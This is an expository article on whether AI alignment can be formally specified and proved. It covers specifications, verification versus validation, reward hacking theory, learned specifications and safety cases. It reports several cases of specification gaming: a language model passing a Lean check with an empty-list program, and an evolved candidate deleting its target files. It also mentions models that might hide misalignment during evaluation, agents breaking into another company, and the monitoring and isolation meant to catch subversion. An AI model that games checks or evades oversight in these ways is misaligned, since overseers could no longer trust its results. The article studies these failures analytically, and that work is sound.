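# Formal specification of alignment, and whether inner alignment can be proved separately from outer alignment

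## Specifications, proofs and training objectives

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them want. What those people want is the *intended goal*, whether or not anyone has written it down. The formal specification of alignment is the attempt to define mathematically what it means for a system to be aligned, so that someone could prove that a particular system is. Researchers usually divide the problem into outer alignment and inner alignment, and a central question is whether someone could prove inner alignment while only assuming outer alignment. The subject draws on two disciplines that share little vocabulary. Specifications and proofs come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, while policies, objectives and priors come from machine learning and statistics.

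### Specifications and machine-checked proofs

A *specification* is a formal statement that a system either satisfies or does not. For an ordinary program, it is a condition on the program's behaviour, usually in two parts. The precondition limits the inputs the program has to handle, and the postcondition states what must be true of the output. A division program might have the precondition that the divisor is not zero, and the postcondition that the result times the divisor equals the number divided. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) points out that a specification that is too weak lets faulty programs pass, and an incorrect one can reject programs that work.

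*Verification* means showing that a system satisfies its specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) contrasts tests, which try finitely many inputs, with proofs, which cover all possible inputs. A program that accepts lists of any length has infinitely many possible inputs, so testing alone cannot cover them all.

A formal proof covers every case with a finite chain of steps. Each step is a definition or axiom laid down in advance, or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. The rules are mechanical, so a computer can check every step without interpreting the symbols. Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq are programs that help people write and check such proofs. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, or many attempts by a large language model, but checking it requires neither and doesn't depend on who or what produced it.

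The checker itself has to be reliable. Lean therefore leaves the checking to a small core program, the kernel. *What is the kernel?*, an online guide, explains that this way nobody has to trust the much larger body of code that makes the tool pleasant to use. Kernels can also contain errors, but according to *Lean4Lean* (2024) these are rare and tend to occur where the developer never thought to test, so the paper contributes a second, independent implementation of Lean's checker. The developers of Lean (2026) list several such kernels in different programming languages, since a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug that neither would catch alone. The Lean reference manual describes a further safeguard for when someone might submit a malicious proof, in which a person writes the theorem in a trusted setting and a separate tool confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly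 that theorem.

These precautions make an error in checking the proof about as unlikely as any software error can be, but they don't establish whether the theorem was the right one to prove.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a program *f* takes a list of numbers and should return the same numbers in ascending order. A first attempt at a specification might read:

> For every list *l*, the list *f*(*l*) is in order.

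"In order" needs a definition. *Software Foundations*, an online textbook that uses Coq, defines it with three rules in its chapter *Insertion Sort*. An empty list is in order. A list with one element is in order. A longer list is in order if its first element is no larger than its second and the list without its first element is in order.

Now take a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list. The proof that it meets the specification is short enough to give in full:

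1. For every list *l*, *f*(*l*) is the empty list, because the program is written that way.
2. The empty list is in order, by the first rule of the definition.
3. Therefore *f*(*l*) is in order for every list *l*.

Every step is valid and a proof checker would accept it. The program is also useless. LiteratePrograms' *Insertion sort (ACL2)* gives the standard repair, which is to require in addition that the output be a permutation of the input, meaning the same elements, each occurring the same number of times:

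> For every list *l*, the list *f*(*l*) is in order and is a permutation of *l*.

The empty-list program now fails on the input [3, 1, 2]. The repaired specification allows only one output for each input, since a collection of numbers has only one ascending order. It still doesn't limit running time, so a program that takes a century to sort a hundred numbers would satisfy it.

A real sorting program can meet the stronger condition. Insertion sort sets the first element aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first element at its proper place. The first lemma in the proof is that inserting a number into a sorted list yields a sorted list. The program's output is sorted for the empty list, and if it is sorted for every list of some length, the lemma implies that it is also sorted for every list one element longer. The output is therefore sorted for lists of every length. A second lemma,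 that insertion neither loses nor duplicates elements, is used in the same way to prove that the output is a permutation of the input. This form of argument, called mathematical induction, lets a proof of a page or less cover infinitely many inputs.

A mistake very close to the one in the first specification has occurred in practice. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. One Lean task called for a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. The specification required the result to be in order and, for every *x*, that *x* be in the result exactly when *x* is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. A model submitted a program that returns the empty list for every input, together with a proof, and Lean accepted it. An empty result contains no *x*,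 so both sides of "exactly when" are false and the condition holds. Any ordered selection from the input without repeats would also have passed. To exclude these answers, the specification needed to require separately that the result have the same members as the input and that no member occur twice.

### Verification and validation

The proof in that case was sound, but the specification was wrong. Software engineers distinguish verification, which compares a system with its specification, from *validation*, which checks that the specification matches what its writers intended. Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* credits the computer scientist Barry Boehm with describing verification as checking whether one is building the product right, and validation as checking whether one is building the right product.

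Validation cannot be done entirely by proof, because a proof connects one formal statement to another, while the intention behind a specification is an informal requirement in somebody's mind. Software Foundations quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis on this point: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means."

Formal work can still help. The textbook suggests writing the specification in two different ways and proving them equivalent. It does this for "in order", which it defines first by comparing neighbouring elements and then by comparing every pair. This would catch a slip in either formula, but not a condition missing from both. Both definitions omit the permutation condition, so the empty list satisfies both.

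Examples are a better guard against omissions. Lahiri describes a method that starts from pairs of inputs and correct outputs. A good specification should accept each pair but reject the same input with an altered output. For sorting, the first specification above accepts the input [3, 1, 2] with the output [1, 2, 3], but it also accepts that input with the empty list as output, which shows that it is too weak. The method also caught an error that experts had missed. Reviewers had labelled as "strong" a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required only that every element of the result appear in both lists, without repeats, so the empty list satisfied it. The method still needs a source of correct pairs, and Lahiri concludes that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct.

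Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each combination of language and data source to see how often specifications go wrong in this way. They judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from the original. The sample is small, and language models had translated many of the specifications from one formal language to another, so the figures are weak evidence about how often careful human authors make these errors.

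A high verification rate can also be misleading when the programs have almost no specification to satisfy. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier system that has a language model write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples on a standard set of short programming problems, but 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. The researchers note that a program without such a reference can still be correct. In their own system, every accepted program has one, yet between 11% and 15% of the accepted programs failed hidden tests.

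### Policies and their value

A sorting program receives one input and returns one output, whereas a system that acts in the world, such as a game player or a robot controller, receives observations one after another and responds to each. A *policy* is a rule that gives the system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every history of observations. In a video game, the observations may be the pixels on the screen and the actions may be the player's moves.

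To compare policies, designers commonly attach a number, the *reward*, to each step, with higher numbers for better results. The rewards over a whole run add up to a total. Chance usually plays some part, so the same policy can collect different totals on different runs. The *value* of a policy is its expected total, the average over all possible runs with each run weighted by its probability. If π stands for the policy and *r*₁, *r*₂, … for the rewards at successive steps, then

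> *V*(π) = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …],

where E denotes that weighted average. When runs have no fixed end, theorists often multiply the reward at each successive step by a further power of some number below 1, which keeps the sum finite.

To see how a policy's value is calculated, suppose an agent meets ten objects in turn and may eat or skip each one. Each object is equally likely to be red or brown. Eating a red object, which is food, gives a reward of +1, eating a brown one, which is poison, gives −1, and skipping gives 0. A policy of eating only red objects has an expected reward of ½ per object, so its value is 10 × ½ = 5. A policy of eating every other object, starting with the first, regardless of colour has a value of 0, because each object eaten is equally likely to give +1 or −1.

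If the objects instead strictly alternate, starting with a red one, both policies eat exactly the five red objects and have a value of 5. A policy's value therefore depends on the environment, and two policies that differ greatly in one environment may be indistinguishable in another.

### Training as a search

Engineers produce the policy of a modern AI system by training rather than writing it by hand. They start with a model, such as a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Each setting of those numbers gives a different policy, and training is a search through the settings. The *base objective* is the function that training uses to score and select models. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes all the numbers a little at a time in the direction that improves the score. Evolutionary algorithms instead copy the models with the best scores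 and vary the copies at random. In these algorithms, the base objective is called a fitness function.

A base objective, like a specification, stands in for the intended goal and can fail to match it. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected researchers' accounts of evolutionary searches that had produced unwelcome results. In one case, researchers used the program-repair system GenProg on a faulty sorting program and scored each candidate repair by testing whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another case, the score measured how closely a program's output matched target files. One candidate deleted those files, and it and all its competitors then received perfect scores.

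A specification for sorting applies to every list, but training can compute a score only on the cases that developers supply, which are the training data or, for an agent, the training environment. *Deployment* is the use of the system after training, on cases that training may not have included.

The example of the ten objects simplifies an experiment from the same collection, in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were safe to eat. The best networks ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score well by eating after a punishment and abstaining after a reward, whatever was in front of it. Once the experimenters knew what to look for, they easily fixed this by randomising the order. The training score had not revealed the problem, because the networks that had learned the wrong thing scored highly.

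Learning theory describes the same difficulty in terms of hypotheses, which are candidate accounts of how the data arise. A *prior* is the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. By Bayes' rule, the learner then multiplies each weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observed data, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a learner starts with a weight of 0.6 on "everything is edible", 0.3 on "every other object is edible, starting with the first" and 0.1 on "red objects are edible". A red edible object followed by a brown poisonous one refutes the first hypothesis, leaving the alternation hypothesis with a weight of 0.75 and the colour hypothesis with 0.25. Further objects that alternate in the same way leave these weights unchanged, because both hypotheses predict all of them. The prior alone therefore determines which hypothesis the learner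 favours until a break in the pattern, such as two red objects in a row, separates the two.

An ordinary neural network's design and training method make some solutions easier to reach than others. In practice, this acts as a prior, although nobody specifies one explicitly.

Outer alignment means that the base objective captures the intended goal. A test that checked only whether a list was in order did not capture the goal of sorting. Inner alignment, in the broad sense, means that the trained system pursues the base objective both on and outside the training data.

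## Why a proof of alignment needs a formal definition of alignment

The specification of a sorting program takes one line. Nobody has written the corresponding line for an aligned AI system, and until someone does, a proof of alignment has nothing to establish. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A proof establishes a formal statement.
2. "This system is aligned" does not become a formal statement until someone defines the system, the environment it acts in, and alignment itself.
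3. A proof of some other statement bears on alignment only through a further claim that links the two. As long as alignment has no formal definition, that claim is a matter for validation and not for proof.

So anyone who wants to prove a system aligned has to define alignment formally first. Otherwise, they would have to prove some other property and defend its relevance to alignment by means other than proof.

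### What a theorem about alignment has to define

Mathematicians write most of their proofs in ordinary prose, but these proofs still establish formal statements because they concern objects with exact definitions, such as prime numbers. A patient reader can therefore expand them into steps that a computer could check. Nobody can do this with a proof about "what the developers want", because no definition determines which steps are valid.

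For the agent that meets red and brown objects, whether alignment can be proved depends on how the system, the environment and "aligned" are defined. Suppose the system is the policy of eating exactly the red objects, and the environment is any sequence of red and brown objects in which every red object is food and every brown one is poison. Suppose also that "aligned" means the agent eats all the food and none of the poison. The proof that this system is aligned then takes one step, since the red objects are exactly the food. In an environment with some red poison, the same policy is not aligned. If "aligned" meant only that the agent eats no poison, a policy of eating nothing would count as aligned even though the agent would starve.

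All of these definitions are harder to give for a language model. The system might be the neural network alone, or the network together with the software tools it can operate. The environment includes anything a user might type and, for a model that acts, whatever its actions affect. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction for a therapy. The work is harmless as far as we know today. If a new pathogen turned out to rely on a closely related interaction, the same work could also have harmful uses, and a cautious definition of alignment might no longer permit it. A definition that accounts for such consequences needs a description of the environment that includes them.

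Großmann also explains why alignment has to be defined before a system is judged. Nobody can observe intentions directly, so unless the relevant intention is fixed in advance, people can describe almost any harmful result as unintended afterwards. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. It might reasonably have counted as aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, the system would count as misaligned under a test based on eventual consequences. Such a test also leaves open how many years of consequences to count, which a theorem would have to specify.

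A proof that alignment cannot be verified also needs a formal definition of alignment. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) claims to prove that no general procedure can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. The paper first fixes a single Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer program) and a single alignment property *P*.

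### The link between the theorem and the goal

Suppose someone proves that a system has some property *S* and wants to conclude that the system is aligned. If alignment has a formal definition, *A*, they can try to prove that *S* implies *A*. Otherwise, the implication can't be stated formally, so it can't be proved, and people have to judge whether *S* is enough.

Even with a formal definition, someone would still have to use that judgement to validate *A*, but they could focus it on one statement that reviewers can read, criticise and test with examples. In the Lean task on removing duplicates from a list, the error was in the specification. The checker correctly accepted a proof of *S*, but *S* did not match what the task was meant to require. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) follows safety engineering in separating validation from verification.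 Developers validate the specification before they design the system, and verify the system afterwards.

### Leike's four parts

In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022), Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, sketched what a full proof would involve. He sees two ways to keep all future AI systems aligned. Researchers could stay ahead of AI capabilities indefinitely by developing new alignment techniques for each generation of systems, or they could find one comprehensive solution that works however capable systems become. His sketch concerns the comprehensive solution, and he says he does not know whether one is possible.

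Leike's proposal has four parts. The first is a formal theory of what it means for a system to be aligned with a principal, the person whose wishes the system should follow. The theory has to allow precise statements about any system, each of them true or false, in a form that a theorem prover can check. The second is a process for eliciting values, which supplies the content of those wishes. At the time, Leike's team hired people over the internet to rank a model's responses, which he called "just slightly better than the laziest thing we could do". He wants a process that includes all of humanity, runs outside any technology company and can adapt as values change. The third part is training techniques that produce fully aligned systems, and the fourth is verification tools that work on the most advanced systems.

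The formal theory would define alignment, the elicited values would specify what the principal wants, and training would produce the system. Someone could then state "this system is fully aligned" as a mathematical theorem and use the verification tools to prove it. The formal theory could also be useful before that stage. Leike suggests that once researchers have a formal notion of success, computers could search for training algorithms that come closer to it.

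He thinks the hardest part is probably either the formal theory or the verification. Verification is "definitely very hard", partly because a theorem about a large network would be enormous. But he is far less certain how hard the theory is, and his estimates of its difficulty span many more orders of magnitude. The field had no such theory in 2022, and he was not sure how to approach one. He lists several requirements for a candidate theory, such as handling tasks that the principal cannot understand, and says that no existing work meets most of them. He also says that researchers do not know exactly what "fully aligned" means. His own team had a more modest goal, which was to build a system aligned enough to help with alignment research without causing harm or grabbing power.

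### How much the argument requires

On a strong reading of the argument, proving a system aligned requires a complete formal account of human values. On a weaker reading, it requires only some formal statement that is sufficient for the purpose at hand.

The premises support only the weak reading. They require a formal statement and a defensible link from it to alignment, but they do not restrict the statement's content. The strong reading needs the further premise that only a complete account of human values could have such a link. That premise is a claim about values and a system's abilities, and it does not follow from the nature of proof. It is plainly false for a sorting program, but more plausible for a system that acts across a whole economy without supervision, because such a system could damage anything its specification leaves out.

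Even a definition of full alignment need not contain a list of human values. In Leike's sketch the formal theory and the elicited values are separate parts, so the theory can define a relation between three things:

> Aligned(*s*, *e*, *v*): the system *s*, acting in the environment *e*, is aligned with a principal who has the values *v*.

This relation could be defined for arbitrary *v*, much as the definition of a permutation applies to any list. Applying it to a particular person would require specifying *v* for that person. A theorem might also cover every *v* in some class, for instance if the system is supposed to learn *v* from the principal's behaviour. Nobody would then have to write down the values, but someone would still have to formally define the class and how behaviour reveals values.

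*The Specification Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic about fixed specifications. It accepts that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences, and Constitutional AI, which trains it on written principles, make systems more helpful and less harmful. It does not deny that values can be represented formally. But it argues that such methods are safety measures for tools and do not solve alignment for autonomous systems, because the specification stays fixed. If this is right, one formal statement may be enough for a tool, while no fixed statement is enough for an autonomous agent. That would be compatible with the weak reading, since a statement that suffices for one purpose may fail for another. It would also mean that a valid proof about an autonomous agent could lose its relevance over time, as the proved statement matched people's wishes less closely.

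One objection to this argument is that developers may not need to prove alignment, because proving a narrower property would be enough. Großmann thinks general guarantees are out of reach but accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives can be achievable under restricted conditions, and mentions limiting an agent to approved actions. A short program between the model and the outside world could block every action not on a list. Proving that only listed actions get through would not require analyzing the network, because the result would hold whatever the model does.

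This is a good reason to reject the strong reading, but it is consistent with the weak one, because "only listed actions get through" is a formal statement. Concluding from that statement that the agent is safe also requires assuming that no sequence of listed actions does serious harm. That assumption is doubtful if the list includes sending emails, because the theorem doesn't limit what the emails contain. Shortening the list makes the assumption easier to defend but also makes the agent less useful.

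### Learning the specification from examples

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define, so developers might train a neural network to recognise it and use that network as the specification. They would collect examples of behaviour, have people judge them, and train a network *g* to predict the judgements as scores between 0 and 1. If *f* is the system whose alignment is in question, the specification could then be:

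> For every input *x*, *g*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is at least 0.9.

This is a formal statement because, after training, *g* is a fixed function that a computer can calculate, even if nobody understands how it produces its scores. A defender of the argument should therefore grant that a learned specification provides the required formal statement without anyone having to write a definition by hand.

Leike considers the same possibility in his discussion of verification. Because the values people supply will be fuzzy, he expects that verification may have to use a learned specification, perhaps another neural network. He objects that this specification is itself faulty, and asks how anyone could ensure that a proof relative to it solves the problem or even makes progress.

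In the example of the red and brown objects, suppose the developers cannot define food, so they train *g* on recorded sequences in which people marked each choice as right or wrong. Food and poison happened to alternate in every recording, starting with food, so *g* might learn to mark eating at odd positions and skipping at even ones as right. A policy of eating every other object, starting with the first, would then satisfy *g* on every possible sequence, and the proof would be trivial. But once the objects come in random order, half of what the agent eats will on average be poison. The proof is still correct, but *g* is wrong because it learned to judge choices by position instead of by whether the object is food.

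A written specification can contain an equally bad mistake, but reviewers can read it and may notice that it never mentions the colour of the objects. With a large network, they have to rely mostly on trying examples. The method Lahiri describes, pairing correct outputs with altered ones, would work here too and might expose this error if someone thought to break the alternation. But testing can cover only finitely many cases, and the proof assumes that *g* is right in every case. Proving that *g* is correct would not solve the problem, because that proof would need another specification to compare *g* with.

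Großmann argues that reward models (networks that score a model's outputs during training), preference data and written principles all shift the alignment problem into the specification. Learned specifications may still be the best available, because they can capture distinctions that nobody knows how to formalise. A proof relative to one would guarantee alignment only to the extent that *g* agrees with the people whose judgements it imitates.

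### Arguing from evidence

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist then spending a year at OpenAI, said in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022) that progress in any science requires either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory. For years, AI alignment seemed to him to have neither. He changed his mind because researchers could experiment on new systems such as GPT-3, though the field still lacked a mathematical theory.

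Much of engineering does without mathematical proofs of safety. Engineers argue from evidence that an aircraft is safe enough, rather than proving that it will never crash, and AI developers could do the same for their systems. Such an argument usually takes the form of a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, which is a weaker claim than that it is safe without exception.

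Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, has set out claims of the kind that a safety case might contain. It is to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will examine four claims:

- The models' training gave them no incentive for subversion.
- Even demanding evaluations and deliberate attacks by testers fail to bring it out.
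- No model has tried it while OpenAI's own staff were using it.
- If a model did reason its way towards subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

The claims support one another. If monitors could not detect the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record in internal use would be weak evidence against it. "Subversion" has no mathematical definition here, and assessors have to decide whether a given behaviour counts. A safety case therefore also needs its terms explained, but explanations in words are enough.

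OpenAI adopted the idea for training after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment.

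Bu Shuqing's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) describes what the documentation has to cover. To reduce misaligned behaviour at its source, developers review the training data and repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating. They contain the model in a hardened, isolated computing environment and keep attacking that environment themselves to find gaps. They monitor the model during training, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. A colleague then looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Each senior leader who reviews the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and if a new problem might invalidate it, a plan for pausing the affected runs takes effect.

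In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and relied heavily on security and isolation during research, because it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Security and isolation can protect people even if the model is misaligned, so a safety case can give good grounds for continuing a training run without giving grounds to believe that the model is aligned.

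The objection from evidence is partly correct. A developer who wants a proof of alignment needs a formal definition of it, but one who wants only a reasonable case for safety does not. The second developer gives up the coverage that a theorem provides. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes alignment as a problem of showing that something is absent, and argues that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited.

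Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a figure Navaie offers as an analogy and not as a target for AI. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, *n* hours of testing without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Demonstrating the aviation rate by testing alone would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system. Running many copies at once could shorten the wait, but the result would still hold only if the tests resembled real use. Navaie also points out that an advanced model might hide its misalignment during evaluation, in which case a passed test could itself be a sign of deception.

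A theorem would cover every case in the environment it describes, including cases nobody thought to test, but nothing outside that description. It could not establish that the description fits the real world or that the specification matches what people want. A safety case can address these questions because it may draw on any relevant evidence. If someone proved a theorem about an AI system, it would naturally belong in a safety case, alongside the arguments that link its definitions to the actual system and to the intended goal.

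It is uncertain how strong a safety case for AI can be at present. OpenAI acknowledges that it is challenging to make one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Navaie checked ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. The sample is tiny and one person did the coding, but evidence without an independent check is a weak basis for a safety case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but he did not think that all of them together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

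Leike expressed a similar view in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. For systems vastly smarter than humans, he wanted much more confidence than "a bunch of empirical evaluations" could give. He hoped for some formal verification or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, but said nobody yet knew what this would look like.

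## Why the intended goal is hard to specify

A formal definition of alignment has to describe a goal that people hold only informally. Großmann divides the difficulty into three problems. The normative problem is to decide what the goal should be. The epistemic problem is to find out what people want and what consequences an action will have. The dynamic problem is that the goal changes over time, partly because AI systems change it. Training makes all three worse, because a search for high-scoring policies can exploit mistakes in the written goal.

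### Choosing a target

Suppose a patient asks a medical assistant for the strongest sleeping pill on the market. The instruction is to name the pill. The patient may intend to sleep well before a job interview, and if the pill would be dangerous for this patient, naming it goes against the patient's interests. Großmann lists five possible targets, taken from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Whoever writes the specification has to choose among them, or state which takes priority when they conflict.

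The choice is harder when a system serves many people. Großmann cites results from social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, which imply that no single objective can satisfy every condition one might reasonably impose. Even a narrow aim such as removing bias requires contested judgements. One method for removing bias from numerical representations of words deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Its developers had to decide which associations were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning.

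*The Specification Trap* goes further, using an argument from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so some conflicts between them have no correct resolution. A reward function, however, scores every outcome on a single scale. If Berlin was right, any such function either weights the values arbitrarily or leaves some of them out. If developers instead keep several objectives separate and discard only the options that are worse on every count, the system still has to pick one of the remaining options when it acts. Unless it asks a person every time, its choice is either arbitrary or based on a hidden weighting.

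This is a strong argument against any formula that is supposed to rank all outcomes correctly. It is weaker against a specification, which only has to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. If a moderator could defend either keeping or deleting a post, the specification can permit both, even if the choice is arbitrary. People with different values would still have to agree on which options are acceptable.

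Gabriel and Keeling (2025), whose reply Großmann discusses, accept that values differ and propose aligning AI with principles chosen by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. He is right, but the move may still help, because people who disagree about a verdict often accept the court that delivers it. A formal theory could also treat the principles as an input, like the values *v* in Aligned(*s*, *e*, *v*), though its theorems would not show whether the process was fair.

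### Inferring goals from behaviour

When the target is what one person wants, researchers have tried to infer it from behaviour, because people can rarely state all their goals. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes what a person does and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This requires an assumption about how well the person pursues their goals, and people make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens when the algorithm does not know in advance how rational the person is.

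They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*). Suppose someone always takes the apple when offered an apple or a slice of cake. At least three descriptions fit:

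| Planner | Reward for apple | Reward for cake | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | +1 | −1 | Apple |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | +1 | Apple |
| Takes the apple whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Apple |

The planner in the second row belongs to someone who loves cake and unfailingly picks what they like least. This sounds absurd, but it predicts the same choices as the first row, and a similar description exists for any person. For every planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

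> (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*).

A rational agent with reward *R* and an anti-rational agent with reward −*R* therefore follow the same policy. An assistant that accepted the second description would serve this person cake. The observer cannot tell the two agents apart by watching longer, because they behave alike even in situations the observer has not yet seen. The ambiguity remains even though Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy.

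Any reward function fits any policy if the planner is chosen to match. An earlier theorem, applied to this case, shows that whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

Scientists often settle such ambiguities with Occam's razor, by preferring the simplest hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the hypothesis. Turning (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*) adds only two minus signs, so the two pairs have nearly the same complexity. Any pair that fits the behaviour determines the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The planner that ignores rewards adds almost nothing to the policy, so the pair containing it is close to the simplest possible. These results assume a programming language that can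 express basic operations such as negation briefly, because a language could otherwise be designed to describe the true pair in one character.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description people would find sensible is more complex than these strange ones. They argue that a sensible description has to record the strength of every bias, and that judgements about what counts as a bias vary between cultures and even within one person. These points suggest that the sensible description is complicated, but not that a much simpler one exists. Behaviour comes from a complicated brain, and the shortest program that reproduces it might well include a representation of the person's goals. The laws of physics may be complicated too, but few people conclude that a preference for simplicity would lead physicists away from them.

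That reply doesn't help us choose *R* over −*R*, which requires an assumption beyond simplicity. A modest one would be enough, for instance that people usually choose what serves their goals. Less extreme cases need stronger assumptions. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy gambling, or may want money and misjudge the odds. A good assistant would explain the odds in the second case, but may not need to in the first.

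Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and hold that observation alone cannot supply them. They do not think the task is hopeless. People often agree about what others want, which suggests that they already share such assumptions. But anyone who formally defines what a person wants in terms of behaviour has to include such an assumption in the definition and validate it. The same is true of assistance games, in which a machine learns a person's reward function through interaction.

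### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Mistakes in a specification would matter less if doing better by the specification always meant doing at least as well by the intended goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is so. They compare a true reward, which captures the intended goal, with a proxy used in training. Each policy π then has a true value *V*₁(π) and a proxy value *V*₂(π). The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

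> *V*₁(π) < *V*₁(π′) and *V*₂(π) > *V*₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if the set of policies contains a pair, π and π′, for which switching from π′ to π raises the proxy value and lowers the true value. If the set contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy value never lowers the true value.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with each clean room worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone has a higher proxy value than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true value. In this setting, a designer can safely leave out details that together matter no more than the least important detail left in.

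The picture changes when the robot may act at random. Consider three policies in the same house, with a proxy that pays only if every room is clean:

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean all three rooms | 3 | 3 |
| B: clean two rooms | 2 | 0 |
| C: clean nothing | 0 | 0 |

The rewards are unhackable on these three policies because the proxy gives B and C the same value but never reverses the true order of any pair. Adding a policy that follows A with probability ⅓ and C otherwise makes the rewards hackable. This policy has a value of 1 under both rewards, which makes it worse than B by the true reward and better than B by the proxy. The ranking of A, B and C comes from an example by Skalse and colleagues, with numbers added here for illustration.

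The reversal happens because B falls at different points between the worst policy and the best under the two rewards. Under the true reward, B is as good as following A two-thirds of the time, but under the proxy it is only as good as never following A. Any mixture that follows A some of the time, but less than two-thirds, is therefore worse than B under the true reward and better than B under the proxy. Such reversals are impossible only if every policy falls at the same point under both rewards, which means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

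Skalse and colleagues prove a more general theorem for environments with finitely many states, all reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two. Rewards depend on the current state and action, and a policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state. The set of policies must contain an *open set*, which roughly means that it includes some policy together with every small variation in its action probabilities. Under these conditions, if two reward functions are unhackable and neither gives every policy in the set the same value, they rank all policies in the set identically. The result still holds when only good policies are considered, because the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one also contains an open set.

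If the set of policies is finite, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without giving them all the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, which is that the visit counts of the different policies must not all lie on a single line. A policy's visit counts record how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The theorem could apply to neural networks, because computers store numbers with limited precision and a given network can therefore represent only finitely many policies. But the theorem shows only that an unhackable proxy exists. To recognise one, developers would need to know how the true reward ranks the policies.

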